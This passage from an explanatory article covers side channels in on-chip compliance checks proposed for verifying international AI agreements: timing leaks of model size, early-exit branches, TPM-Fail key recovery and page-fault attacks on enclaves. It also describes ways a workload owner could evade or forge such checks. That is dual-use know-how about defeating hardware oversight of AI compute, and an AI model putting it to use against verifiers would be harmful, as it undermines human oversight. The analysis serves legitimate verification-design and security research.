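# What an on-chip compliance check reveals through its timing, power draw and memory access

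## How an on-chip compliance check works and who can observe it

An on-chip compliance check is a program that runs on protected hardware in or beside an AI chip, examines the job on that chip, and outputs only whether the job follows a stated rule. The rule might cap the computation used to train a model, or limit a data centre to models on an approved list. The output is a pass or fail with a digital signature, which lets a distant party confirm that a genuine device produced it.

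The idea of an on-chip compliance check comes from research on how states could hold each other to agreements about AI. A government that limits its own AI development wants evidence that its rivals do the same, but neither side wants foreign inspectors reading its models and code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, that would check compliance without such inspectors. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary processor, the guarantee processor, which would check locally whether the rules are being followed and release only the result.

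Even if a compliance check's output is limited, an outsider can measure how long the check takes, how much power it draws and how much memory it accesses. Any of these may vary with the data the check processes. A measurable by-product of a computation is called a side channel when it depends on secret data. Most of the secrets belong to the workload owner, the party whose model or job the check examines. They include the model's size and architecture, and whether the chip is training the model or serving it to users.

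### Inside an AI server

AI developers train and run large models on accelerators, processors that do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Most accelerators in use are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the compute units in the same package and holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the job's intermediate results. A host, which is an ordinary computer with its own processor and operating system, controls the accelerator. It loads data onto the chip and sends it kernels, the small programs that the chip executes.

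Data moves between these parts at very different speeds. For NVIDIA's H100, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives roughly 3 TB/s between the chip and its HBM, 900 GB/s over NVLink, which joins accelerators to each other, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the bus that leads to the host and the wider network. A checking device reading the HBM through PCIe therefore needs more than twenty times as long as circuitry on the chip might.

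A secure element is a small processor, separate from the main compute units, that holds cryptographic keys and runs approved code. GPUs already contain candidates for the role. Each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 small cores that follow the open RISC-V design, according to a figure cited by Petrie and Aarne. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host's driver and can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers.

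An enclave is a region of a processor's memory and execution that the operating system should not be able to read. Intel, AMD and Arm all offer processor designs with some version of it, and NVIDIA sells a related protection for GPUs called Confidential Computing. Enclave code runs on the same cores as ordinary programs, so it competes with them for caches. A secure element has its own core but shares the chip's memory and power supply. Either one can therefore leave traces outside its boundary.

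In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and software with a key only it holds, and a remote party checks the signature. NVIDIA describes the steps in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre chips. A software agent on the host collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA. The agent sends the measurements to a remote service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, daily or whenever the customer asks.

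Attestation is already a basic compliance check, but the evidence it uses holds no secrets. Correctly configured chips of the same type carry the same firmware, so the time an attestation takes reveals almost nothing about the customer's work. A full compliance check reads the job itself, which differs from customer to customer, and those differences can show in how the check runs.

### What a check could read and what it outputs

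Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data for a guarantee processor. It could read the HBM by direct memory access, without involving the host's processor, to test claims about a model's architecture or take snapshots of the job's state. It could read the kernels the host sends, which helps if the accelerator can be trusted to execute them faithfully. It could read the network traffic between accelerators, which can reveal a large training run even when each chip on its own appears to be doing standard matrix multiplications. Hardware performance counters would supply totals of arithmetic operations, patterns of memory access and the load on the links. Finally, it could measure power draw, which is hard to falsify without physical changes to the machine and which an existing flexHEG prototype relies on.

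Counters and power draw are useful as evidence because they vary with the job, which also makes them classic side channels. Someone else with a power meter could measure the same variation in power, including while the check runs.

The location of the guarantee processor determines how much extra activity it causes. Petrie and Aarne consider placing it on the accelerator's own die, in the HBM, in the network card, or in a replaceable server-management module that plugs in over PCIe. They favour what they call an interlock, a component on the only path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, because it can examine traffic that would pass through it anyway. A processor that reads from the HBM adds memory traffic that competes with the job for bandwidth. A slight slowdown of the job is then a sign that a check is under way, and the length of the slowdown gives a measure of the check.

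The raw readings must then be used to judge whether a job complies. One approach is to keep logs for human auditors, which Petrie and Aarne consider suitable only where the owner accepts sharing the details. Software could instead classify an unmodified job from its clock cycles, memory use and communication patterns, though it would raise some false alarms. Developers could declare every operation in advance or as it happens, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random portion of the results to check the declarations. Another option is a restricted programming framework that would make forbidden jobs hard to write.

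For the recomputing approach, Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can keep pace with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, which is about half a per cent of the chip's computing power. It could recompute only part of the chip's work, and which part it recomputes would affect how long it runs and which memory it accesses.

Every method produces a signed certificate that the guarantee holds, which the owner may show to others or keep private. For jobs that span many chips, Petrie and colleagues describe a chain of receipts. Each device records how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it contributed to a result, other guarantee processors add up the figures, and the last receipt shows only that the model took fewer FLOP than an agreed total. Petrie and colleagues call the user who makes the claim the prover and the party that receives it the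 verifier.

In the flexHEG designs, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to run its cryptographic algorithms without revealing information through timing or power, and they see dedicated encryption hardware as a way to reduce such leaks. They set no similar requirement for the program that reads the weights, counts the operations and decides between pass and fail, although it handles the data that the owner most wants to keep private.

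### A worked example: hashing the weights

A compliance check could hash the model weights held in an accelerator with 80 GB of memory, the capacity of an H100. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint (32 bytes for the common SHA-256), and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The check would go as follows.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the workload owner cannot replay an old verdict.
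2. The guarantee processor reads the weights out of the HBM and hashes them.
3. It compares the fingerprint with a stored list of models that the agreement permits.
4. It signs "pass" or "fail", together with the random number, using a key in the secure element.

This check is weak as verification. An owner could leave a permitted model in memory while the chip works on something else, and a frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so each device would hold and hash only part of it. The check is still close to ideal for studying leaks, because it does one thing and outputs one bit.

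Suppose the list contains ten models, so the verifier learns from a pass that the chip holds one of the ten. Suppose also that the check stops reading at the end of the weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fills 14 GB and one with 35 billion fills 70 GB. The larger model takes about five times as long to hash and uses roughly five times the energy. Its footprint, the amount of distinct memory that a program touches, is also five times as large. If all ten models differ in size and the verifier can time the answer precisely enough, the verifier can identify the model from the duration, even though the signed bit was meant to conceal the model's identity.

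### What exists and what is only proposed

Firmware attestation is commercially available, though Fleet Intelligence supports it only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Checks of the job itself are still prototypes and plans. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using enclaves to produce credible records of how a model was trained. Petrie and colleagues point to a prototype from OpenMined, which develops privacy software, in which an evaluator tests a model inside protected hardware and neither side learns more than the score.

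A guarantee processor built into the chip is further away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier development. They recommend retrofitted parts as the faster route. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features in the chip to whistleblower programmes, and groups flexHEG with devices that tap the network between chips. It also concludes that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. There appear to be no published experiments on a deployed treaty check, so the evidence on leaks has to come from enclaves, secure elements and accelerators in other uses.

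Legislation has moved faster on the narrower matter of chip location. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip in reply to a ping. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement them.

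The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was still needed had agreed to include the act in the final package, which Congress still had to pass.

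Without waiting for the vote, NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (specialised firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). When NVIDIA first described the service, it said that use was optional and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs and is meant to help verify their identity and location during export inspections.

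It is unclear how NVIDIA will establish a chip's location. Its technical introduction explains telemetry and firmware integrity but gives no method for locating a chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not specified a timetable or procedure for the geographic checks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communication latency, but NVIDIA's description does not confirm that either is used to locate chips.

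A location check can time how quickly a chip answers a trusted landmark. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 2-millisecond round trip cannot be more than 300 km away. A chip only 50 km away could answer much sooner, which would reveal its location more precisely than the rule requires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device delay its responses so that the measurement only just confirms the expected region. The chip in this example would wait until the full 2 milliseconds had passed. Because the delay can only make a chip appear farther away, it gives the owner more privacy without making it easier to cheat.

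None of these measures examines the job on the chip, but they do add an observer. The agent streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud about the host, the GPUs and their links, including power and temperature readings. A compliance check on the same machine would contribute to those readings, along with everything else running there.

### Who is watching

In ordinary confidential computing, a company rents a server from a cloud provider and puts its data in an enclave to protect it from the host, which includes the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the provider's own staff. Most research on enclave leaks treats the host as the attacker, because the host decides when enclave code runs and which memory it gets, and can interrupt that code at will.

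Under an international agreement, the workload owner often runs the host itself. The owner may be a national laboratory or an AI company in its own data centre, and it already knows everything about the job, so an attack that lets the host infer the size of the model reveals nothing new to it. The observers who matter are the verifier, including through any sensors it has installed, co-tenants (other customers whose jobs run on the same hardware), and a foreign cloud operator if the owner rents its machines abroad. Baker and colleagues include power meters in the data centre among their proposed verification layers, so some plans give the verifier a legitimate sensor on the power supply from the start.

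An owner that runs the host can also study the check in order to evade it. Petrie and Aarne describe this problem in a scheme that saves effort by authenticating only a random selection of network packets. The verifier needs to keep that selection secret, but if the encryption hardware switched on only for the selected packets, an attacker could watch its activity and learn which packets were safe to alter. They conclude that the hardware would probably have to run all the time.

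Their threat analysis focuses on this kind of cheating, especially by states, which can assign hundreds of specialists to the task and may have helped design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne observe that getting around a licensing rule might mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, while stealing data might require compromising only one. Exploiting a side channel takes even less effort when the observer doesn't have to compromise any device.

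The table lists the observers and what each can access. The entries are inferences from each observer's position, because nobody has measured these leaks on a treaty check.

| Observer | What it can measure of the check | What it already has from the job | What the check might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier at a distance | The verdict and the delay between request and answer | Only what the owner declares | Anything that changes the delay, such as the size of the weights |
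| Verifier with sensors on site | Power draw over time; volume and timing of network traffic | The same readings while the job runs | A cleaner signal, if the check treats the data more regularly than the job does |
| Foreign cloud operator running the host | Start and stop times, memory pages touched, performance counters, power telemetry; physical probes | Run time, memory allocation, power and traffic, plus the contents unless Confidential Computing hides them | Details of the protected contents |
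| Co-tenant | Delays on caches, memory and links that it shares with the check; changes in clock frequency | Noisy signs of the neighbouring job through the same resources | A short pattern that repeats with every check, which makes averaging easier |
| Chip vendor with a telemetry service | Power, temperature and errors, as often as the agent samples them | The same readings for the job | Little, unless the check runs on an otherwise idle chip |
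| Workload owner running its own host | Everything in the cloud operator's row | Everything about the job | When the check ran and which data it sampled |

The third column of the table is easy to overlook, but it matters because any measurement of a compliance check should count only what an observer learns beyond what they could already learn by watching the job itself. An experiment that recovers a model's size from the check's power draw means little if the job's own power draw also reveals it.

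Let *S* be the secret, *J* what the observer measures from the job alone, *V* the verdict and *C* what the observer measures from the check. The extra leak from the check is the conditional mutual information *I*(*S*; *C* | *J*, *V*), the number of bits by which *C* reduces the uncertainty about *S* for someone who already knows *J* and *V*.

For example, a check might hash a model's weights and pass when the model is equally likely to be any of ten, each a different size. A distant verifier has no measurements of the job, so an accurate timing of the check gives it log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, enough to identify the model. A cloud operator that watched the weights arrive in the accelerator's memory learns nothing from the timing because it already knows their size. The owner also learns nothing, because it already knows which model is on the chip.

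The location of a sensor can also affect what an observer learns. In the flexHEG scheme for counting operations, data that one accelerator sends to another carries a prefix with the operation count of every device that contributed to it. Petrie and Aarne allow 28 bytes for each contributing accelerator, so the prefix would grow to about 450 KB in a training run on 16,000 accelerators, the number they cite for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Encryption hides a message's contents but generally leaves its length visible. An observer who taps a single link could therefore learn the approximate size of the whole cluster from the length of the prefix, which the job's own traffic on that link might not reveal. An observer who taps every link in the data centre learns nothing new from the prefix, because they can already count the accelerators.

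## How the duration of a check reveals what it examined

A verifier in another country has only one measurement of a compliance check besides the verdict: the delay between its request and the answer. For a check that reads a model's weights from start to finish, that delay follows a simple formula:

*T* = *a* + *S*/*B* + noise

Here *T* is the delay, and *a* is the fixed time taken by the network round trip, starting the program and signing the verdict. *S* is the number of bytes the check reads, and *B* is the rate at which it reads and hashes them. The noise is whatever varies from run to run, such as network queues and competition with the job for memory bandwidth.

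Leaving out fixed overhead, a guarantee processor that hashes at an assumed 10 GB/s needs 2 seconds for a chip that holds 20 GB of weights and 6 seconds for one that holds 60 GB. A person could detect that 4-second difference with a stopwatch. PortSwigger's *New hacking technique overcomes ‘network jitter’ issue* reports that researchers using conventional methods over the internet had detected differences as small as 10 microseconds, which is 400,000 times smaller.

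A faster reader narrows the gap but does not close it. The table repeats the calculation with the H100 bandwidths given earlier, assuming hashing keeps up with each link.

| Reading rate | 20 GB of weights | 60 GB of weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB/s (assumed hashing speed) | 2 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 0.16 s | 0.47 s | 0.31 s |
| 3 TB/s (HBM) | 6.7 ms | 20 ms | 13 ms |

To turn a delay into a size, the observer needs *a* and *B*. Anyone who can buy the same chip can find both by timing the check on two sets of weights of different known sizes. If 10 GB takes 1.3 seconds and 30 GB takes 3.3 seconds, the rate is 10 GB/s and the fixed cost is 0.3 seconds, so a later check that takes 4.3 seconds suggests 40 GB. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design and code to be open source so that rival states can audit it, which would also make this calibration easy.

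The estimate depends on the observer knowing *B* accurately. If the job uses the HBM heavily during the check, the check reads more slowly than it did on the observer's own chip. A 5% error in *B* causes a 5% error in the estimated size, or 1 GB for a 20 GB job.

Random noise matters less at this scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 ms adds an error of about 1 GB to the size estimate, so the observer can use a single answer to distinguish sizes 4 GB apart with an error rate of only a few per cent. An 80 GB memory has room for about 20 such steps, so one answer can reveal roughly four bits about the job in addition to the one-bit verdict.

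Network jitter, the random variation in a network's delays, hides a check's duration less well than it might seem to. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues explain that jitter largely determines how many measurements a remote attacker needs. PortSwigger describes their way around it, in which two requests reach the server at the same moment and the order of the answers shows which took longer. This works for differences as small as 100 nanoseconds. Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef introduced further methods that jitter on the network path does not affect. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have a reliable clock. If a carelessly designed certificate included both the start and finish times of the check, the verifier could work out the exact duration without any of these methods.

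### One chip's share of the model

*S* is the amount of data on one chip, which may be a small part of the model. A check that reads 20 GB could have read a complete model of that size or one hundredth of a 2 TB model spread across 100 accelerators. If every chip in a data centre reports separately, the verifier can add up the sizes, but the total is an upper bound on the model's size, because a serving cluster often keeps many copies of the same model. If the owner's software combines the reports into one result for the whole cluster, the delay depends on the slowest chip and therefore on the largest amount of data held by any one chip.

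The duration also depends on which data the check reads. A training job usually stores several numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages that the training algorithm maintains. A check that reads all the memory in use would take 6 seconds both for a serving job with 60 GB of weights and for a training job with 15 GB of weights that stores four equally large numbers per weight.

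Repeated checks could help show whether a job is training or serving. A serving job also stores intermediate results from its users' conversations, which take up more or less memory as traffic changes unless the software reserves a fixed block for them. Check durations that rise in the afternoon and fall at night would suggest serving, while a constant duration would be more consistent with training. These inferences are based on how the jobs use memory, and nobody has tested them on a compliance check.

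### Branches in the checking program

Two jobs of identical size can take different times to check if the program does different work on them. The most common cause is early exit, where a program stops as soon as it has the answer. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for approving firmware updates does this. It goes through the submitted signatures one at a time, skips unauthorised and duplicate signers, and returns as soon as it has counted enough valid signatures. This timing leak is harmless because whoever submits the update already knows the signatures.

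Stopping early would cause more trouble in a check of the job. Suppose a check divides 20 GB of weights into 1 GB blocks, compares each block's fingerprint with that of an approved model, and stops at the first mismatch. At 10 GB/s, a fail after 0.3 seconds means that the third block differs. A fail after 1.9 seconds means that the first 18 blocks match and the nineteenth does not, as would happen if the owner had retrained only the last layers of the approved model. The timing could therefore reveal how the owner built the model, which the verdict was supposed to conceal.

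Early exit affects how long a pass takes when the rule allows several ways to comply. An agreement might permit a job if the model is on an approved list, is below a size limit, or has a medical exemption. A program that tries these conditions in order and stops at the first success takes longer for a medical model than for one on the list. The difference is noticeable only if each condition takes substantial work to check. Comparing one 32-byte fingerprint with ten others takes well under a microsecond, which is hard to detect from a distance, whereas running a test on the model could take seconds.

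Extra steps for suspicious jobs have a similar effect. A check that classifies unmodified jobs could start with a quick look at the performance counters and run a fuller analysis only if they show signs of training, such as heavy synchronised traffic between accelerators. If the quick look takes 0.2 seconds and the fuller analysis another 3, a pass after 3.2 seconds shows that the job resembled training, even though the check cleared it.

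Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large language model running locally could carry out such a review by reading the kernel logs and usage statistics for signs of disguised jobs. A language model takes longer to run the more text it reads and writes, so a complicated job would take longer to review than a simple one. They estimate that an accelerator processes about 10 kernels per second and that each takes about 1 KB to describe, which comes to 36 MB an hour. A job that launched kernels at twice that rate would produce twice as much log data, and any program that reads the entire log would take about twice as long.

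The times at which checks run can also reveal information. Petrie and Aarne mention that the devices in a large cluster could run a joint check each time the owner saves a snapshot of the weights. An observer who saw verdicts arrive every three hours would then learn how often the owner saves a snapshot, without timing any single check.

### A log that grows with the number of accelerators

The flexHEG operation counter logs 28 bytes for each contributing accelerator, consisting of a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count of operations. Data from outside the cluster also gets an entry, with a 32-byte hash so that an auditor can later confirm what the data was. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million sources would be roughly 30 MB.

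The counter needs a separate entry for each accelerator to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. With separate entries, B's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A takes the higher value for each accelerator instead of the sum, so it reports 3,000.

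An observer who cannot tap the network and sees only the final verdict might still estimate the cluster's size from how long the check takes. To certify that a training run stayed under a limit, a guarantee processor has to add up the entries in the log. At an assumed 100 nanoseconds per entry, with one entry per accelerator, that takes 1.6 ms for 16,000 accelerators, 10 ms for 100,000 and 100 ms for a million. If the check also hashes 20 GB of weights, these differences are small beside the 2 seconds of hashing, but they are larger than the 10-microsecond timing differences that researchers have resolved over the internet.

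Petrie and Aarne note that intermediate devices could summarise groups of counts if the log became too long. This would also weaken the link between the length of the log and the size of the cluster. The groups must not overlap, or the double counting returns.

### Transfer times on an H100

The closest measurement on an AI accelerator comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, 2026). The paper studied an H100 in Confidential Computing mode, attached to a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. In this mode the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory, so small transfers between that memory and the driver (the software that operates the GPU) go through the GPU System Processor, one of the candidates for running compliance checks.

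To read data, the driver sends the processor a request, the processor encrypts the data and copies it into a buffer in ordinary shared memory, and the driver collects and decrypts it. The host can see the buffer and the request queue, but not the contents of the messages.

Gu and colleagues intercepted all 4,394 such transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the lifetime of one virtual machine and recorded how long each took. For transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, size made little difference because most of the time went to making the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer, for both reads and writes. This fits the formula at the start of this section, in which *a* outweighs *S*/*B* until *S* is large enough. A check that reads 20 GB handles about 5 million times as much data as one of the larger transfers, so its fixed time would do very little to obscure how much it read.

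The host might also be able to time such a check by watching the request queue. Gu and colleagues found that the queue's headers and position markers are unencrypted, so an attacker can follow the progress of each call. A host can find the queue by scanning, because the table that lists the queue's addresses begins with its own address. If a compliance check ran on the GPU System Processor and used the same queue, the host could see when the request went in and when the reply came out.

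Gu and colleagues took their timings from inside the driver, where an outside observer would have no access. They call the result only a potential side channel and did not use it to recover a secret. The path they timed carries relatively small transfers, while bulk data such as model weights probably goes through the GPU's separate copy engines. The measurement shows that an operation's duration on this processor depends on the amount of data, even with encryption switched on. No one has tested how accurately a host could read a model's size from a check on the same chip.

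### TPM-Fail: a signing key recovered from timing

Secure elements have a longer record of timing attacks, including a well-documented one on signing, the last step of every compliance check. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a secure element, found in almost all modern computers, that stores keys and signs statements about the software a machine has loaded. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed signatures on TPMs from four manufacturers and recovered private keys from TPMs made by two of them.

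The attack exploits a weakness of a signature scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a private key *d* and picks a fresh random number *k*, the nonce, for each message. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*H*(*m*) + *dr*) mod *n*

*H*(*m*) is the hash of the message and *n* is a constant. Everything in the equation is public except the nonce *k* and the key *d*, so anyone who learns a single nonce can solve for the key.

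The faulty TPMs leaked only part of a nonce through their timing. They signed faster when the nonce, *k*, began with zeros, because their code skipped the leading zeros when it multiplied by *k*. On a chip made by STMicroelectronics, each leading zero bit saved about 0.2% of the signing time. Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware on a small processor in the chipset, handled the nonce in groups of 4 bits, and skipping a group saved about 1 ms out of 130 ms.

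Moghimi and colleagues first timed a device whose key they knew, to learn which durations went with which nonces. They then timed signatures made with an unknown key and kept only the fast ones, whose nonces were unusually small. Each signature gives one linear equation with two unknowns, the nonce *k* and the private key *d*. Because every signature has a new nonce, the equations alone never determine the key. Adding the fact that all the nonces are small is enough to determine it, and a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) finds the key in a minute or less.

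For the Intel device, 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zero bits were enough to recover the key in 92% of attempts. That is 312 known bits, somewhat more than the 256 bits in the key. One nonce in 16 starts with four zeros, so an attacker needs about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in total.

| Observer | Device | Signature scheme | Signatures needed | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
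| Administrator of the machine | STMicroelectronics chip | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Ordinary user of the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Remote client of a VPN server | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

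Moghimi and colleagues estimated the ordinary-user and remote figures from collections of about 200,000 timings, but they did recover the key in both settings. Their remote client was connected to the VPN server through a single switch on the same local network, so timings taken across the internet would have more jitter.

The ECSchnorr attack, against a related signature scheme, is the nearest match to a compliance check. It used the TPM's quote command, which signs the registers that record what software the machine has loaded, and signing a verdict is essentially the same operation. A workload owner who runs its own host has the administrator's position in the table, and if it recovered the key it could sign any number of passing verdicts. The key protects the verifier, unlike the size of the model, which the owner wants to hide.

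Independent laboratories had approved the STMicroelectronics chip under Common Criteria, an international security standard, against requirements that explicitly cover timing attacks, but they did not catch the flaw. Moghimi and colleagues also found that variable timing is not always exploitable. Signing times on Infineon's TPM varied, but they found no relation to the nonce. Intel's and Nuvoton's TPMs leaked a little about RSA keys, but apparently too little to recover them.

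Both manufacturers fixed the problem. Moghimi and colleagues told Intel in February 2019, and Intel traced the flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released new firmware that November. The flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2019-11090*, covers firmware for servers as well as personal computers. STMicroelectronics supplied a revised chip, which withstood the attack when Moghimi and colleagues tested it in September 2019. Moghimi and colleagues also suggested a stopgap in which the operating system delays every answer until a fixed time has passed, but they warned that this requires a precise upper limit on the signing time, which differs between TPMs.

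### Why random delay only slows an observer

Adding a random delay to each answer seems easier than rewriting the check, and Gu and colleagues include statistical noise in their recommendations for the H100. However, an observer can reduce the effect of the delay by averaging the response times of many answers.

Suppose two jobs differ by 10 ms in how long the check takes. At the rates assumed above, an extra 100 MB of weights would cause that difference, and so would a log with 100,000 more accelerators. Let the noise have a standard deviation *σ* of 100 ms. The average of *N* answers has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*, so it becomes more precise as the answers accumulate. An observer who knows both expected durations draws a line halfway between them, *Δ*/2 from each, where *Δ* is the difference of 10 ms. If that distance equals two standard deviations of the average, the observer picks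 the wrong job about 2% of the time. Solving *Δ*/2 = 2*σ*/√*N* gives

*N* = (4*σ*/*Δ*)² = (4 × 100/10)² = 1,600 checks

At one check an hour, that takes 67 days. A large training run can last that long, and the observer only needs the measured quantity to stay the same.

More noise increases the number of checks an observer needs. A standard deviation of 1 second would raise it to 160,000, or about 18 years of hourly checks. But that noise would barely hide the difference between the 20 GB and 60 GB jobs in the original example, because their 4-second gap is four standard deviations wide and a single check is enough to tell them apart. The owner would need noise with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, on a check that takes 2 to 6 seconds, to make an observer collect 1,600 checks before distinguishing those jobs.

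The observer can also do better than averaging. A program can add a delay but can't subtract one, so the fastest answers are closest to the true duration. This is why Moghimi and colleagues kept mainly the faster half of each group of signatures when they attacked over the network. With a delay drawn evenly from 0 to 346 ms, which has a standard deviation of 100 ms, each answer from the shorter check has a 2.9% chance of arriving earlier than any answer from the longer check could. After 134 checks, there is about a 98% chance that at least one such answer has appeared. If other sources of noise are small, the observer needs less than six days instead of 67.

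An agreement could limit how often the verifier may request a check, which would lengthen the time needed to average out the delays. The limit would have to cover the whole cluster. If 1,600 accelerators hold equal shares of the same model and each answers separately with its own independent delay, a single round of checks yields all 1,600 measurements. Making every check last equally long avoids the problem, because averaging would then reveal no difference.

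## Page faults, caches and performance counters in enclaves

A compliance check that always takes the same time can still leak information to whoever runs the host. The host's operating system manages memory for every program, including those inside enclaves, so the operator can observe which parts of memory the check uses. This could expose the order in which the check reads a model's tensors (arrays of numbers, such as weight matrices) and the size of each one.

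### How page faults reveal what a program is doing

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The operating system keeps a table that maps each 4 KB block of these addresses, called a page, to a physical location. If the table marks a page as unavailable, the processor stops the program and reports a page fault. Normally the operating system then fetches the page from disk and lets the program continue. SGX, Intel's enclave design for single programs, encrypts the contents of the pages but leaves the table under the operating system's control.

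In *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015) demonstrated a three-stage attack in which a hostile operating system uses page faults to follow a program inside an enclave.

1. The attacker runs a public copy of the program outside the enclave and records which pages it uses for different inputs.
2. While the protected copy runs, the operating system makes selected pages unavailable. Each visit to one of them causes a fault that reports the page number. The operating system logs the number, restores the page and blocks the previous one, so that a return visit causes another fault.
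3. The attacker compares the log with the earlier recordings to work out the input.

SGX hides the exact position of a memory access within a page, and one page may hold many functions. Xu and colleagues therefore identified functions from short sequences of page numbers. A program usually reaches two functions on the same page through different sequences of pages, so two or three page numbers in a row were normally enough.

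Page-fault attacks have targeted three widely used programs. FreeType, which draws text, runs different instructions for each character, so the number of faults on a chosen set of pages identifies the letter. Hunspell, a spell checker, looks words up in a table, and the pages it touches depend on the word. The image decoder libjpeg takes a shortcut wherever a row or column of a small block is uniform, so detailed parts of a picture cause more faults than plain ones.

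| Program | Secret input | What Xu and colleagues recovered | Slowdown on Haven | Slowdown on InkTag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (39,719 words) | The whole text without error, in all ten runs | 3.7× | 32× |
| Hunspell | The same book | 89–90% of words exactly, and about 7% more without a prefix or suffix | 25× | 100× |
| libjpeg | An image of 1920 × 1282 pixels | A recognisable outline | 210× | 355× |

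Haven runs unmodified Windows programs inside an SGX enclave, while InkTag relies on a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. On Haven, drawing 5 KB of text took 0.52 seconds under attack, compared with 0.18 seconds normally. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker could hide many such slowdowns in the ordinary delays of a busy cloud. Their timings come from a prototype and leave out any overhead that real SGX hardware would add.

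Each attack needed only one run of the program because page faults, as *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) points out, are free of measurement noise. Random delays meant to hide a check's duration would not change the sequence of page numbers.

### From pages to cache lines

A cache is a small, fast memory in the processor that keeps copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. Each 4 KB page contains 64 lines, so an observer who can distinguish lines sees memory accesses at 64 times the resolution of one who can distinguish only pages. Enclave code shares the cache with other programs, so an attacker can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait while the enclave runs, and then time reading the data back. A slow read means the enclave used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out.

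The last step of the weight-hashing check compares the model's fingerprint with ten approved fingerprints of 32 bytes each. The list fits in one page, so a page fault reveals only that the check consulted it. An attacker watching the cache can learn more if the comparison stops at the first match. The list fills five cache lines with two fingerprints on each, assuming it starts at the beginning of a line, so the last line read narrows the ten models to two. The processor may also load neighbouring lines in advance, which makes the last line read harder to identify, but an attacker who controls the machine can turn that feature off.

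Attackers without that control face far more noise from other programs. Xu and colleagues explain that such attackers must average over many runs, which has mostly limited them to recovering cryptographic keys, because software uses the same key repeatedly. If a compliance check hashes the same model every hour, a co-tenant could also average cache measurements over many runs.

### Interrupting an enclave after every instruction

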